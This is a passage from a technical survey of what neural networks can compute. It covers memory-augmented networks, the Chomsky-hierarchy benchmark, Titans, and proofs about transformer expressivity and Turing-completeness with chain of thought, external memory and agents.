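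*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) cut the training needed for binary multiplication from 30,000 steps to 800. All the trained networks had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. This is a big improvement in reliability, but Price and colleagues also saw error rates below 1% on random numbers, so a low error rate alone does not show that the networks handle long carries correctly.

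### Testing architectures against the Chomsky hierarchy

Each of these papers tested its own design on its own tasks. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models across 15 tasks in a controlled comparison. They grouped the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956 to classify sets of strings. Each level needs a machine with more flexible memory than the level below.

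| Level | Memory required | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | Is the number of b's even? |
| Context-free | A stack, with only the top visible | Reverse a string |
| Context-sensitive | A tape whose length is limited by the input | Write a string twice |
| Recursively enumerable | An unlimited tape | Any task a Turing machine can do |

A stack returns the most recently stored symbol first, so it suits reversing a string but not writing one twice, which requires the first symbol first. The study did not test for the full power of a Turing machine, because none of its 15 tasks was at the top level.

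The five architectures were a plain recurrent network, the same network with one of Joulin and Mikolov's stacks (Stack-RNN), the same network with a tape (Tape-RNN), an LSTM and a transformer. Delétang and colleagues trained them all on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. The score is the average share of correct output symbols, for the best of ten random starting points and several settings. They counted 90% as success. Guessing gives 50% on most tasks, and 20% on modular arithmetic and bucket sort.

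| Level | Task | Plain | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Parity | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Regular | Modular arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 24.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Context-free | Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Context-free | Arithmetic with brackets | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Context-sensitive | Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
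| Context-sensitive | Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Context-sensitive | Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Context-sensitive | Bucket sort | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

The results largely match the theory. Plain recurrent networks succeeded on regular tasks, networks with a stack could also do most context-free ones, and only those with a tape could copy and add. The researchers also found the expected procedures inside the networks. On arithmetic with brackets, the Stack-RNN pushed its running result at each opening bracket and popped it at the closing one. On parity, where a stack doesn't help, it never pushed anything.

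The exceptions also make sense. An LSTM can do bucket sort on an alphabet of five symbols because the task needs only five counters, and an LSTM can count. Binary multiplication needs more steps than any of these networks takes. Transformers fit the hierarchy badly, and Delétang and colleagues suspect the cause is their positional encodings, which take unfamiliar values on inputs longer than those in training.

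Two of the Tape-RNN's five moves jump the head by exactly the length of the input, which makes it easier to write a string twice, and the network could also have extra blank steps for computation. The scores are also for the best run. Averaged over runs, the Tape-RNN scored 90% on writing a string twice, 74% on binary addition and 66% on finding a missing symbol in a doubled string, although its best run scored 100% on all three. The best run shows that the network can learn the procedure, but the average is a better guide to the result of training it once.

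### Why fitting the training lengths proves little

Nearly all of the failing networks did well on strings of up to 40 symbols, and one way to do that is to memorize. When Delétang and colleagues trained the Stack-RNN to reverse strings of fewer than ten symbols, it failed on longer ones, even though it had a stack and reversed strings perfectly when trained on longer examples. There are only 1,022 binary strings of up to nine symbols, so a lookup table is enough to reverse them.

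Memorizing every string is no longer realistic at 40 symbols, since there are about two trillion of them. A network can still succeed without learning a general procedure, though. The plain recurrent network has 256 hidden units, so it could store 40 bits with one unit for each, but it would run out well before 500. A memory that grows and a fixed one that is big enough fit the training data equally well, so which one a network learns depends on its architecture and on luck.

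Delétang and colleagues trained transformers with 5 to 25 layers for between 100,000 and 10 million steps, and the parity score stayed between 49.9% and 52.0%. They call this a hard limit on what scaling can achieve, which is stronger than the evidence supports. As they acknowledge, failing to find good weights doesn't prove that none exist. The limit also depends on how the model produces its output. When the transformer generated its answer one symbol at a time and read back what it had written, it wrote strings twice with 100% accuracy, compared with 52.8% in the main test.

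Success on longer strings is also weaker evidence than it looks. The score is the percentage of individual symbols that are correct, so a network can score 99.9% and still make a mistake in many long outputs. The test strings were random, so even a score of 100% on binary addition does not rule out the failures on long carries that Price and colleagues found.

### Why these designs did not become mainstream

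The networks with memory were slow. A DNC or Tape-RNN processes symbols one after another, so it cannot take full advantage of chips built to do many calculations at once. In the study by Delétang and colleagues, training on string reversal averaged 0.5 hours for the plain network, 0.9 for the Stack-RNN and 4.6 for the Tape-RNN. The networks with memory were also unstable, as the hundreds of restarts and the gaps between best and average runs show.

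That trouble brought little benefit on ordinary language. Joulin and Mikolov tested their stack network on a standard collection of news text and measured its perplexity, or how badly it predicted the next word. It scored 118, better than a plain recurrent network at 129 but slightly worse than an LSTM at 115. The network had learned to use its stacks to keep a fading record of recent words, which does not require a stack.

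Transformers, introduced in 2017, do not have to learn how to write to memory. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes them as networks with a growing memory: the model stores an entry for every token, without compressing it, and retrieves entries by similarity. Transformers keep the NTM's content matching but drop the decisions about where to write, what to erase and when to free a row, which were probably the hardest part to learn. They can also process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. But their computation grows with the square of the text's length, which is why researchers have returned to trainable memory.

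### Titans

Titans is a family of models from Google Research that combines attention over recent text with a small neural network that acts as long-term memory. The memory's contents are its weights, and the model keeps changing them while it is in use. For each token it produces a key k and a value v, and adjusts the memory network M so that M(k) comes closer to v:

new S = η × (old S) − θ × (gradient of the squared error of M(k))

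new M = (1 − α) × (old M) + new S

The model chooses η, θ and α for each token. A surprising token produces a large gradient, which changes the memory more. S carries some of that surprise over to later tokens, and α controls forgetting. To read from memory, the model runs M on a query without changing the weights.

Suppose the memory in Titans is a single weight that starts at 0 and should return 0.6 for the key 1. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 0.6) = −1.2. With θ at 0.25 and no carried-over surprise or forgetting, the weight moves to 0.3 after the first update and 0.45 after a second update on the same pair. A DNC with a focused write head would store exactly 0.6 on the first write. Titans stores its entries in shared weights, so they are approximate and can interfere with one another. This is tolerable for remembering the gist of a long document but works poorly for a tape.

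Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans models of up to 760 million parameters on language modeling, common-sense questions, DNA, time series and finding a piece of information in a very long text (a "needle" test). They report that Titans outperformed other recurrent models and handled inputs of more than two million tokens. According to *Decision Titan* (2026), which applies the design to reinforcement learning from recorded data, Titans improved on an earlier version of test-time memory in needle tests by adding forgetting and carrying over surprise from earlier inputs.

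None of those tests requires the model to copy, sort, add or carry out any other algorithm exactly on inputs longer than those it trained on. Finding a needle tests recall, as the NTM's associative recall task did. The paper's only claim in this area is a theorem that Titans can solve problems outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Standard transformers cannot solve problems outside this class. The theorem implies that Titans should have an advantage in state tracking, such as working out the order of five cups after a long series of swaps, but it concerns only expressibility. Because the memory network and the attention window both have a fixed size, a Titans model at fixed precision is still a finite automaton.

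As with the NTM, other researchers have had trouble checking the results. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, so the researchers reproducing it had to build their own version and test the possible interpretations.

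## Transformers that write out their working

A transformer that writes out its working before answering keeps an entry for every token it writes, and can use these entries as a tape. A transformer that has to answer at once has no such store and can compute much less.

### Answering at once

A transformer with 12 layers applies 12 rounds of attention and arithmetic to its input before it produces a token, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that this fixed number of rounds limits transformers to problems in the class TC⁰, even if their precision grows by a few bits each time the input doubles in length. Circuits can solve every problem in TC⁰ with the same number of layers at every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, where some gates can take a majority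 vote of their inputs. Roughly, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in constant time.

The limit arises because transformers process all tokens in parallel, which also makes them efficient to train. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* therefore predicts similar limits for any other design that scales equally well. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is used in practice. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers that answer without writing out their working tend to place them inside TC⁰.

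Tracking five cups through a series of swaps shows the problem. One can combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for a million, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too few. Nobody has proved that a cleverer method couldn't work with a fixed number of layers. The limit on this task assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe.

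### A tape made of tokens

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) showed in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine without external memory. Their model writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the head's move. The model works out the contents of the one cell it needs from this record, without ever writing out the current tape.

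For example, a small change makes the adding machine from the first section keep counting. When it finishes a carry, it now moves right in a new state, "return", until it reaches the blank after the number, then steps back and adds one again. Here are its first five steps from the tape 01, starting in the state "carry" with the head on cell 2.

| Token | Head on | Symbol there | Source of the symbol | What the token records | Tape afterward |
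|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 2 | 1 | input | write 0, left, carry | 00 |
| 2 | cell 1 | 0 | input | write 1, right, return | 10 |
| 3 | cell 2 | 0 | token 1 | write 0, right, return | 10 |
| 4 | cell 3 | blank | no token has written there | write blank, left, carry | 10 |
| 5 | cell 2 | 0 | token 3 | write 1, right, return | 11 |

To write token 5, the model takes the state, "carry", from token 4. The head started on cell 2, and its four moves so far (left, right, right, left) cancel out, so it is on cell 2 again. Tokens 1 and 3 both wrote to that cell, and token 3 replaced what token 1 wrote, so the cell holds 0. The rule for "carry" on a 0 gives token 5.

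Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, carried out these lookups with the ordinary parts of a transformer. One attention head averages the moves of all earlier tokens, which gives the tape head's position h divided by i, the number of tokens so far. The division makes it harder for the model to compare positions that it computed at different times. For example, cell 2 appears as 2/5 at the fifth token and as 2/7 at the seventh.

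They solve this by also keeping 1/i and rescaling the pair (h/i, 1/i) to length one, which removes i. For example, (2/5, 1/5) and (2/7, 1/7) both become (0.894, 0.447). Two such pairs have a dot product of exactly 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 otherwise. A second attention head uses this to find the earlier tokens that wrote to the current cell, and a term in its score favors the latest. The model then checks that the token it found did write to that cell, and treats the cell as blank if it didn't. Finally, a feedforward layer applies the rule table.

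The construction differs slightly from standard transformers. Each token attends to earlier tokens but not to itself, and the rescaling applies to selected parts of a token's numbers rather than all of them. It also uses hardmax attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token, or splits it equally among tokens that tie for the highest score.

### How much the extra tokens add

The number of tokens a model writes limits how much it can compute, just as running time limits a Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what a model can compute on an input of length n when it writes different numbers of tokens.

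| Tokens written | What becomes possible | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | | TC⁰ |
| About log n | No concrete problem known | Problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Running any finite automaton, including the cup problem | Context-sensitive languages |
| About n² | Finding whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another | |
| Any fixed power of n | Every problem in P | Exactly P |

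In theory, therefore, writing ten tokens of working on an input of 1,000 tokens adds almost nothing, while 1,000 tokens are enough to follow the cups. The upper limits come from running the transformer on an ordinary computer. If the model reads n tokens and writes t more, and each one attends to everything before it, the computer does roughly (n + t)² operations. Writing t tokens therefore lets the model do the work of at most about (n + t)² Turing machine steps, and it can do at least t.

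These results assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so that the model can distinguish positions. Most later constructions are attempts to remove that assumption or another unrealistic one.

### The context window as a queue

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps the number of weights and their precision fixed and lets only the context window grow. It simulates a Post machine, which has a queue in place of a tape. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. The context window behaves the same way, because the oldest token drops out when a new one arrives. One layer with one attention head is enough. The head reads the symbol from the oldest token in the window, the newest token holds the state, and the feedforward part applies the rule. For a longer tape, only the position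 encoding changes, so that the head reads further back.

A queue is slow to search, however. To reach a neighboring cell, the model may have to copy the whole tape, so t steps on a tape of s cells can take about t × s tokens. With 1,000 cells and a million steps, that is about a billion tokens.

*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this overhead by using several queues of increasing size. Cells near the machine's head sit in a short queue that the model cycles through quickly, and distant cells sit in longer queues that it rarely needs. For a machine with k tapes and s cells, each step takes s^(6k/K) tokens, up to a constant factor, where K is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. Ignoring that factor, a machine with two tapes and a million cells takes 1,000 tokens per step if K is 24, but about three if K is 144 (12 layers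 of 12 heads). Each token needs to attend only to a few others at fixed distances, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens back.

The June paper also proved that a fixed-size transformer with a window of s tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s cells. The window therefore limits memory, not running time. Li and Wang cite Ryan Williams's 2025 theorem that any computation of t steps can be done with only about √(t log t) cells. A computation of a million steps would need only a few thousand cells, though the version that uses less memory may take far longer.

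### Counting with softmax attention

All of these constructions use hardmax attention, but real transformers use softmax, which always gives some weight to every token. In principle, multiplying the attention scores by a large enough number makes softmax behave like hardmax, but that number can be very large. In Merrill and Sabharwal's lookup, the right cell scores 1, and if it is cell 100, cell 101 scores about 0.999999995. Putting 99% of the weight on the right cell among 10,000 tokens would require multiplying the scores by about three billion. In 32-bit floating point, both scores round to 1, so the difference between them is lost.

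In *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) avoided the search for a cell by simulating a counter machine. Such a machine has a few whole-number counters and can only add to them, subtract from them and test whether they are zero, but it is Turing-complete. Each token names the transition the machine has just made. Softmax with equal scores takes a plain average, which is enough to count how often each transition has occurred. The model finds a counter's value by multiplying each transition's count by its effect on that counter and adding the results.

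Their example tests whether a string contains an even number of a's. The machine keeps subtracting 2 from the number of a's while the result is above zero, and accepts if it reaches zero. For four a's, the model writes the "subtract 2" token twice and then the "accept" token. For three a's, the count goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the model rejects the string.

This also helps to explain why the transformers that Delétang and colleagues trained stayed at chance on this task. The task is in TC⁰, so the TC⁰ limit cannot be the reason. But it lies outside C-RASP, a small language of counting programs that theorists use to describe what transformers learn in a way that carries over to longer inputs. With chain of thought, C-RASP can express the task.

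Some tasks require more than counting. Jiang and colleagues proved that their model cannot recognize palindromes. Counter machines that read one symbol at a time cannot do so either. For inputs of up to n letters, an automaton whose number of states is a fixed power of n can simulate the model, but it has too few states to distinguish all the possible first halves of a palindrome.

They solved this with relative positions, a fixed rule that uses the binary digits of each token's position to determine which earlier tokens it may count. For the input aba, the a's form the pattern 101. The model writes filler tokens until the text is 21 tokens long, because 21 in binary is 10101, and the digits after its first 0 are 101. It puts a marker there and then does the same for b, whose pattern 010 leads to position 50. The numbers 21 and 50 together encode the input, and a counter machine can work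 with them.

This construction is extremely slow. An input of 20 letters needs more than two million filler tokens before the simulation starts. The counter machine then stores the tape as a number, and to add a symbol it must double that number by repeatedly taking 1 from one counter and adding 2 to another. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that the number of tokens can therefore grow exponentially with the number of Turing machine steps, t. Just counting that many tokens takes numbers with about t binary digits. The proof also multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, and it allows units that jump straight from 0 to 1. It settles a question about softmax attention but doesn't provide a practical way to compute.

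### Three values and a growing model

Brösamle and Eckstein instead kept precision low and let the model grow. Every number passed between layers in their construction is −1, 0 or 1. Positions are written in binary with one number per digit, starting with the ones digit and using −1 for 0, so 11 becomes (1, 1, −1, 1). When the model compares two ten-digit positions by multiplying them digit by digit and adding the results, a match gives 10 and anything else gives at most 8. The gap between cells 100 and 101 is therefore 2, compared with 0.000000005 in the earlier construction, so a modest multiplier is enough to make softmax behave almost like hardmax.

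Some error remains, and a small extra network after each attention layer removes it by rounding any value within ¼ of −1, 0 or 1 to that number. The network can be small because there are only three permitted values. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the number of possible values grows with the length of the text, so the extra network would have to grow in proportion.

The model needs more layers and more width for longer runs, but both grow only with the logarithm of the run's length. It finds the latest token that wrote to a cell by binary search, halving the stretch of text left to search in each layer. It keeps track of the head by writing out the head's position in binary at regular intervals, and later tokens add up the moves since then. A model for a million steps needs about twice as many layers and twice the width of a model for a thousand steps, and about eight times as many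 weights. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that the 16-bit numbers common in practice are precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They wrote a program that turns a Turing machine into such a transformer, and checked the results on random machines.

Each of these models still has a maximum length. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer of fixed precision can handle every length.

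### Writing summaries

A model that records every step uses context in proportion to the computation's running time, even if the tape is short. Brösamle and Eckstein analyze a way around this called summarized chain of thought. After a stretch of working, the model writes a summary of the machine's state, tape contents and head positions. It then drops everything before the summary from its context and continues from the summary alone.

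If the model wrote a summary after every step, it would use nearly all its tokens to copy the tape, but if it wrote summaries rarely, the context would fill up again. The construction makes each stretch of working about as long as the summary it started from, so the total number of tokens stays proportional to t and the context stays proportional to s. For a tape of 100 cells and a million steps, the context holds hundreds of tokens instead of a million or more. The size of the model then depends on the logarithm of s, not of t. Yang and colleagues had already proved a similar result in 2025, but with hardmax attention and higher precision.

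The table compares the main constructions for a machine that takes t steps and uses s cells. It leaves out constant factors. The exponent c can be arbitrarily close to zero if the model has enough layers and heads.

| Construction | Layers and width | Binary digits per number | Tokens written | Context | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | fixed | log t | t | t | hardmax |
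| Merrill and Sabharwal | fixed | log t | t | t | hardmax |
| Li and Wang, June 2025 | fixed | fixed | t × s | s | hardmax |
| Li and Wang, December 2025 | fixed | fixed | t × sᶜ | s | hardmax |
| Jiang and colleagues | fixed | t | exponential in t | exponential in t | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, full working | log t | log log t | t | t | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | log s | log log s | t | s | softmax |

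### Training a transformer to keep a tape

All these theorems show that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that theirs does not imply training will find them. The experiments are more limited, and in most, researchers train the model on worked examples that spell out each step.

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, trained transformers to write out the whole tape at every step with a small edit. In their format for 4324 + 139, the model first rewrites the sum as 432e+13j(1,3). The letters mark the digits being added (a stands for 0, b for 1 and so on, so e is 4 and j is 9), and the brackets hold the carry, 1, and the result so far, 3. The next line is 43c+1d(0,63), and the last is the answer, 4463. Nearly all the work is copying, which transformers can learn to do on texts longer than those they were trained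 on if some of their attention heads see only the nearest few tokens.

A model with 150 million weights, trained on numbers of up to 50 digits, added 100-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time. Similar models multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit and three-digit numbers with about 97% accuracy. Results varied considerably between training runs. If mistakes are independent, 98% accuracy over 100 steps implies about 99.98% accuracy per step, and a run of 1,000 such steps would succeed about 82% of the time.

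Hou and colleagues also built ten random Turing machines, each with 5 states and 15 symbols, and trained a transformer on each to predict the next step. The transformers were almost perfect on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. But the test covered only a single step, and the researchers note that errors could build up over many steps. Their proof that transformers can run such programs also assumes that no short sequence ever repeats, because the model finds its place on the tape by matching the last few tokens. A tape with a long row of zeros breaks that assumption.

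Jiang and colleagues prove a result about an idealized learner that sees all inputs up to some length and, among the transformers that write the correct working for all of them, prefers small and simple ones. For any task their counting programs can express, if the training inputs are long enough, the transformer this learner chooses is correct on inputs of every length. The theorem does not specify the training length needed, and gradient descent is not this ideal learner.

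They tested the idea by training transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 100 symbols. The tasks were recognizing primes, powers of two, divisibility, greatest common divisors and products, with numbers written in unary (5 as aaaaa) or binary. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Unary, lengths 201–300 | Binary with relative positions, lengths 201–300 | Binary without them, lengths 1–100 | Binary without them, lengths 101–200 |
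|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 100 | 100 | 95.00 | 0.40 |
| Powers of two | 99.96 | 100 | 82.80 | 0.06 |
| Division | 99.99 | 100 | 76.40 | 0.02 |
| Greatest common divisor | 99.70 | 100 | 70.20 | 0.03 |
| Multiplication | 99.98 | 100 | 64.40 | 0.02 |

The theory predicts this pattern, because counting is enough for unary numbers, where only the quantity of each letter matters, but binary numbers need relative positions. The networks cannot have used the proof's padding method on binary inputs of 100 letters, since it would take more than 2¹⁰¹ filler tokens. The experiments support the theory's prediction about which tasks carry over to longer inputs, but they do not show that networks learn the proof's construction at scale.

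Brösamle and Eckstein tested their theory on Sudoku. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard solver that fills in a cell, continues until it hits a contradiction, and then backtracks. One group of models kept the full working in context, and the other wrote a summary of the solver's state after every 512 tokens. Six-layer models that wrote summaries learned the solver well. A model of the same size without summaries did badly when trained on puzzles that needed up to 16,384 tokens, even on puzzles that needed far fewer, and longer training only partly helped.

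Merrill and Sabharwal's result suggests that the remedy is more precision, because in their construction the number of digits grows with the text while the model stays the same size. Brösamle and Eckstein's result suggests a larger model instead. Changing from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but going from six layers to eight fixed the problem. This is modest evidence, from one task and one pair of model sizes, for Brösamle and Eckstein's theory, which uses softmax attention and low precision.

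The most striking result came from a larger, 12-layer model that wrote summaries. It trained only on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens of working, but it solved 99.96% of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which took between one and nine million tokens. If its mistakes are independent, it is far more reliable than the arithmetic models above, with a fatal mistake about once in tens of millions of tokens.

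Summaries make this possible because the state of a Sudoku solver stays about the same size however long the search lasts. Each stretch of working looks like those in training, and a longer search only requires more of them. A task whose tape keeps growing would need longer and longer summaries, and the model would again have to handle lengths it had never seen.

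## Language models with memory outside the model

Every construction in the previous section lets the context window, the number of digits in each number, or the model itself grow with the computation. The language models people use have a fixed size, precision and context window. On their own they are finite automata, and to compute more than a finite automaton can, they need memory outside the model and a program that calls them repeatedly.

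### One model for every length, or one for each

"A transformer can add numbers" may mean that one fixed transformer can add numbers of every length (the uniform reading), or that for each length, some transformer can add numbers of that length (the non-uniform reading). Only the uniform reading amounts to Turing-completeness, as explained in the first section.

A fixed window rules out the uniform reading for any language model without outside memory. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of at most 4,096 tokens, and always picks the highest-scoring next token. It has about 10¹⁹²⁴⁷ possible windows. Because this number is finite, some window must recur if the model keeps generating, and because the next token depends only on the window, the model then repeats itself forever.

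According to *Position*, nearly all published proofs that transformers are Turing-complete implicitly use the non-uniform reading. These proofs all need a longer window for longer inputs, and only two keep the precision fixed. *Position* treats them as useful estimates of the resources a computation needs, not as proofs of Turing-completeness.

This objection seems right for constructions that add layers, width or digits, because those change the machine. It applies less well to constructions where only the context window grows, since a Turing machine also uses more tape on longer runs. But deployed models have a fixed context window, so the objection holds for them.

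### What fixed precision rules out

Qiao and colleagues prove that no single transformer with fixed precision does arithmetic correctly at every length, even if it has an unlimited window and writes out its intermediate steps.

The sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, but in the arithmetic that Qiao and colleagues assume, the model must get some of them wrong. It marks each token's position with angles that advance by a fixed amount per token. A rounded angle has only finitely many possible values, so the position code repeats after some number of steps, C. The softmax function divides by a total over all tokens, which overflows once enough identical tokens contribute to it, and the attention head then returns nothing. For long enough sums, adding C more copies of "+1" therefore has no effect on the next token. The model writes the same working for both sums, token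 by token, and reaches the same final answer, although the correct answers differ.

The proof guarantees this only for extremely long sums. With four decimal places, C can be as large as about 63,000, and the proof then requires more than six trillion copies of "+1" per layer. It also relies on the overflow rule, but ordinary 32-bit numbers go up to about 3 × 10³⁸, so a softmax sum would not overflow this way on real hardware.

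### How much one token can matter

Qiao and colleagues also consider transformers with unlimited precision, and ask how much the scores for the next token can change if someone changes one earlier token. For a transformer with L layers and an input of n tokens, the change is at most

C × (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

where C is now a constant that depends on the transformer. The reason is easiest to see in a model that averages all earlier tokens equally. After one layer, changing the first token shifts the entry at position j by 1/j. The second layer averages these shifts, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is about ln n, so the change at the end is about (ln n)/n. That is 0.007 for 1,000 tokens and 0.000014 for a million.

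Suppose the model must choose each token by a fixed margin, so that the chosen token's score exceeds every other score by at least ε. Changing one digit in a long sum changes the answer, so the model must at some point write different tokens for the two sums. The text before that point differs only in the one digit. For the chosen token to change, some score must move by at least ε, but in long enough inputs, changing one digit cannot move any score that far. Therefore, no fixed transformer can do arithmetic at every length with a fixed margin.

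Depth weakens this limit. In a 12-layer model the logarithmic factor is (ln n)¹¹, which is larger than n until n reaches about 5 × 10¹⁷ tokens, so the bound places no useful limit on such a model at any length people use.

Without the margin, Qiao and colleagues show only that training has probability zero of producing a transformer that does the task at every input length, provided the number of acceptable ways to write out the working grows slowly enough as inputs get longer. Each pair of inputs that need different tokens confines some of the model's weights to a thin slice of their possible values, and the slices get thinner as inputs get longer. The proof works only if the weights have unlimited precision. A computer has only finitely many possible weight settings, so, as Qiao and colleagues point out, the probability would not be zero if even one of them worked. They leave open whether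 an unlimited-precision transformer is Turing-complete without such conditions.

These results are consistent with the proof by Jiang and colleagues that softmax transformers are Turing-complete. The bound assumes that attention scores stay within a fixed range, while Jiang and colleagues multiply the scores by the natural logarithm of the input's length. Without the multiplier, as with the Neural Turing Machine's content matching, a token that scores 10 above all the others gets only about 2% of the attention among a million tokens. With it, a token that scores just 2 above the others before multiplication gets 99.9% among 1,000 tokens and 99.9999% among a million. The multiplier, which standard transformers lack, lets one token keep its influence at any length.

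### What the surrounding program adds

When a text is longer than the model's context window, some program has to select which part the model processes next. *Position* calls this program the context manager and shows that it largely determines what the whole system can compute. The table assumes that the model never changes.

| What the context manager does | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
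| Replaces older text with a short summary | At most what a finite automaton can |
| Shows the oldest tokens, then deletes one and adds one new token at the end | What a Turing machine can with a tape in proportion to the input |
| Does the same, but may add two tokens | Anything a Turing machine can |
| Lets the model read and write an outside memory | Anything a Turing machine can |

A system that only summarizes reads its input once, from left to right, and carries forward a note of limited length. It cannot check whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal. Commands that compress earlier text in this way exist in coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, but a tool that can also read and write files is not subject to the limit. (The summaries in Brösamle and Eckstein's construction escape it because the window grows with the tape.)

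A context manager that can run Python programs is Turing-complete no matter which model it calls. A Turing-completeness result for a language model is therefore interesting only if the program around the model is too simple to do the computing itself.

### A language model as the processor

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) combined Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged, with a dictionary that stored a piece of text under each name. The program connecting them was deliberately simple. It mostly copied text into prompts and recognized assignments in the model's replies, which a finite automaton can do.

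The system simulates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The dictionary has an entry for each tape cell, one for the head's position, and one for the current state's prompt. Suppose the machine is in state A with its head on cell 42, which holds 0. The program inserts the 0 into the prompt for state A and sends it to the model. The model replies with text that means "write 0, add one to the position, and use the prompt for state B next". The program makes those changes and repeats the process.

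The model can receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tested all of them with the model set to give its most likely answer, and every reply was correct. A run of any length will therefore be correct, provided that the memory can grow and the model always answers the same prompt in the same way. Some other language models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else", so Schuurmans wrote the prompts without such instructions.

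Schuurmans later objected that the program for reading replies still performed part of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removed that program. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, receives a fixed set of instructions and the first two symbols of a long string. It adds one or two new symbols to the end of the string, and the first symbol is deleted. Each symbol records the contents of a tape cell and, where necessary, the machine's state and a marker that helps to move the head. Simulating the same universal machine takes 2,027 rules, and the researchers checked that the model applied every one correctly.

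Only 16 of the rules produce two symbols, but they are essential. If every rule produced one, the string could never get longer, and the system would have no room for a growing tape.

The method is extremely slow when the head moves right. For a string of n symbols, moving the head left takes 2n calls to the model, but moving it right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to move left and 980,400 to move right.

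In both systems the model acts as a lookup table, with 29 entries in one and 2,027 in the other. Schuurmans and colleagues note that a table of four-symbol sequences could do the same job if symbols were added in the same way. They conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already. Universality in this sense is evidence that a model can follow a small set of rules exactly, but not that it can devise an algorithm.

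### Agents

An agent, in the current sense, is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, with access to tools and a memory. Qiao and colleagues prove that for every Turing machine there is an agent, built from transformers of fixed size and precision, that gives the same answers on inputs of any length. One transformer decides whether to stop, and another carries out a step of the computation. Four simple tools test whether the computation has ended, cut out the part of the memory around the machine's head, put the new version back, and clean up the final output.

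In their format, the machine's state appears in the text just before the symbol under the head. Here is the machine from the first section adding one to 1011.

| Cycle | Memory | What the transformer sees | What it writes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 1 *carry* 1 | 1 *carry* 1 | *carry* 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 0 *carry* 1 0 | 0 *carry* 1 | *carry* 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 *carry* 0 0 0 | 1 *carry* 0 | 1 *halt* 1 |
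| End | 1 *halt* 1 0 0 | | |

This does not conflict with the limit on single transformers, because the transformer that carries out the steps never sees a long text.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Neural Paging*, give a similar proof, which they describe as a restatement of earlier results. They store the tape in fixed-size blocks, each labelled with an address, and the model fetches the block it needs. The proof requires fetching by exact address, so it does not cover the many agents that search their notes for text with a similar meaning, a method that sometimes returns the wrong note. Chen and Liu also propose a small separate network that learns which blocks to keep in the window, but they tested their bounds only on artificial sequences of requests, without a language model.

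These systems resemble the Neural Turing Machine, in which a controller also works on a separate memory. The main difference is that their memory is not differentiable. Reading a dictionary entry or replacing a piece of text is all or nothing, so gradient descent cannot trace an error in the final answer back to what the model wrote a thousand steps earlier. However, reads and writes are exact. People supplied the procedures for these systems, whereas the Neural Turing Machine learned its procedures from examples.

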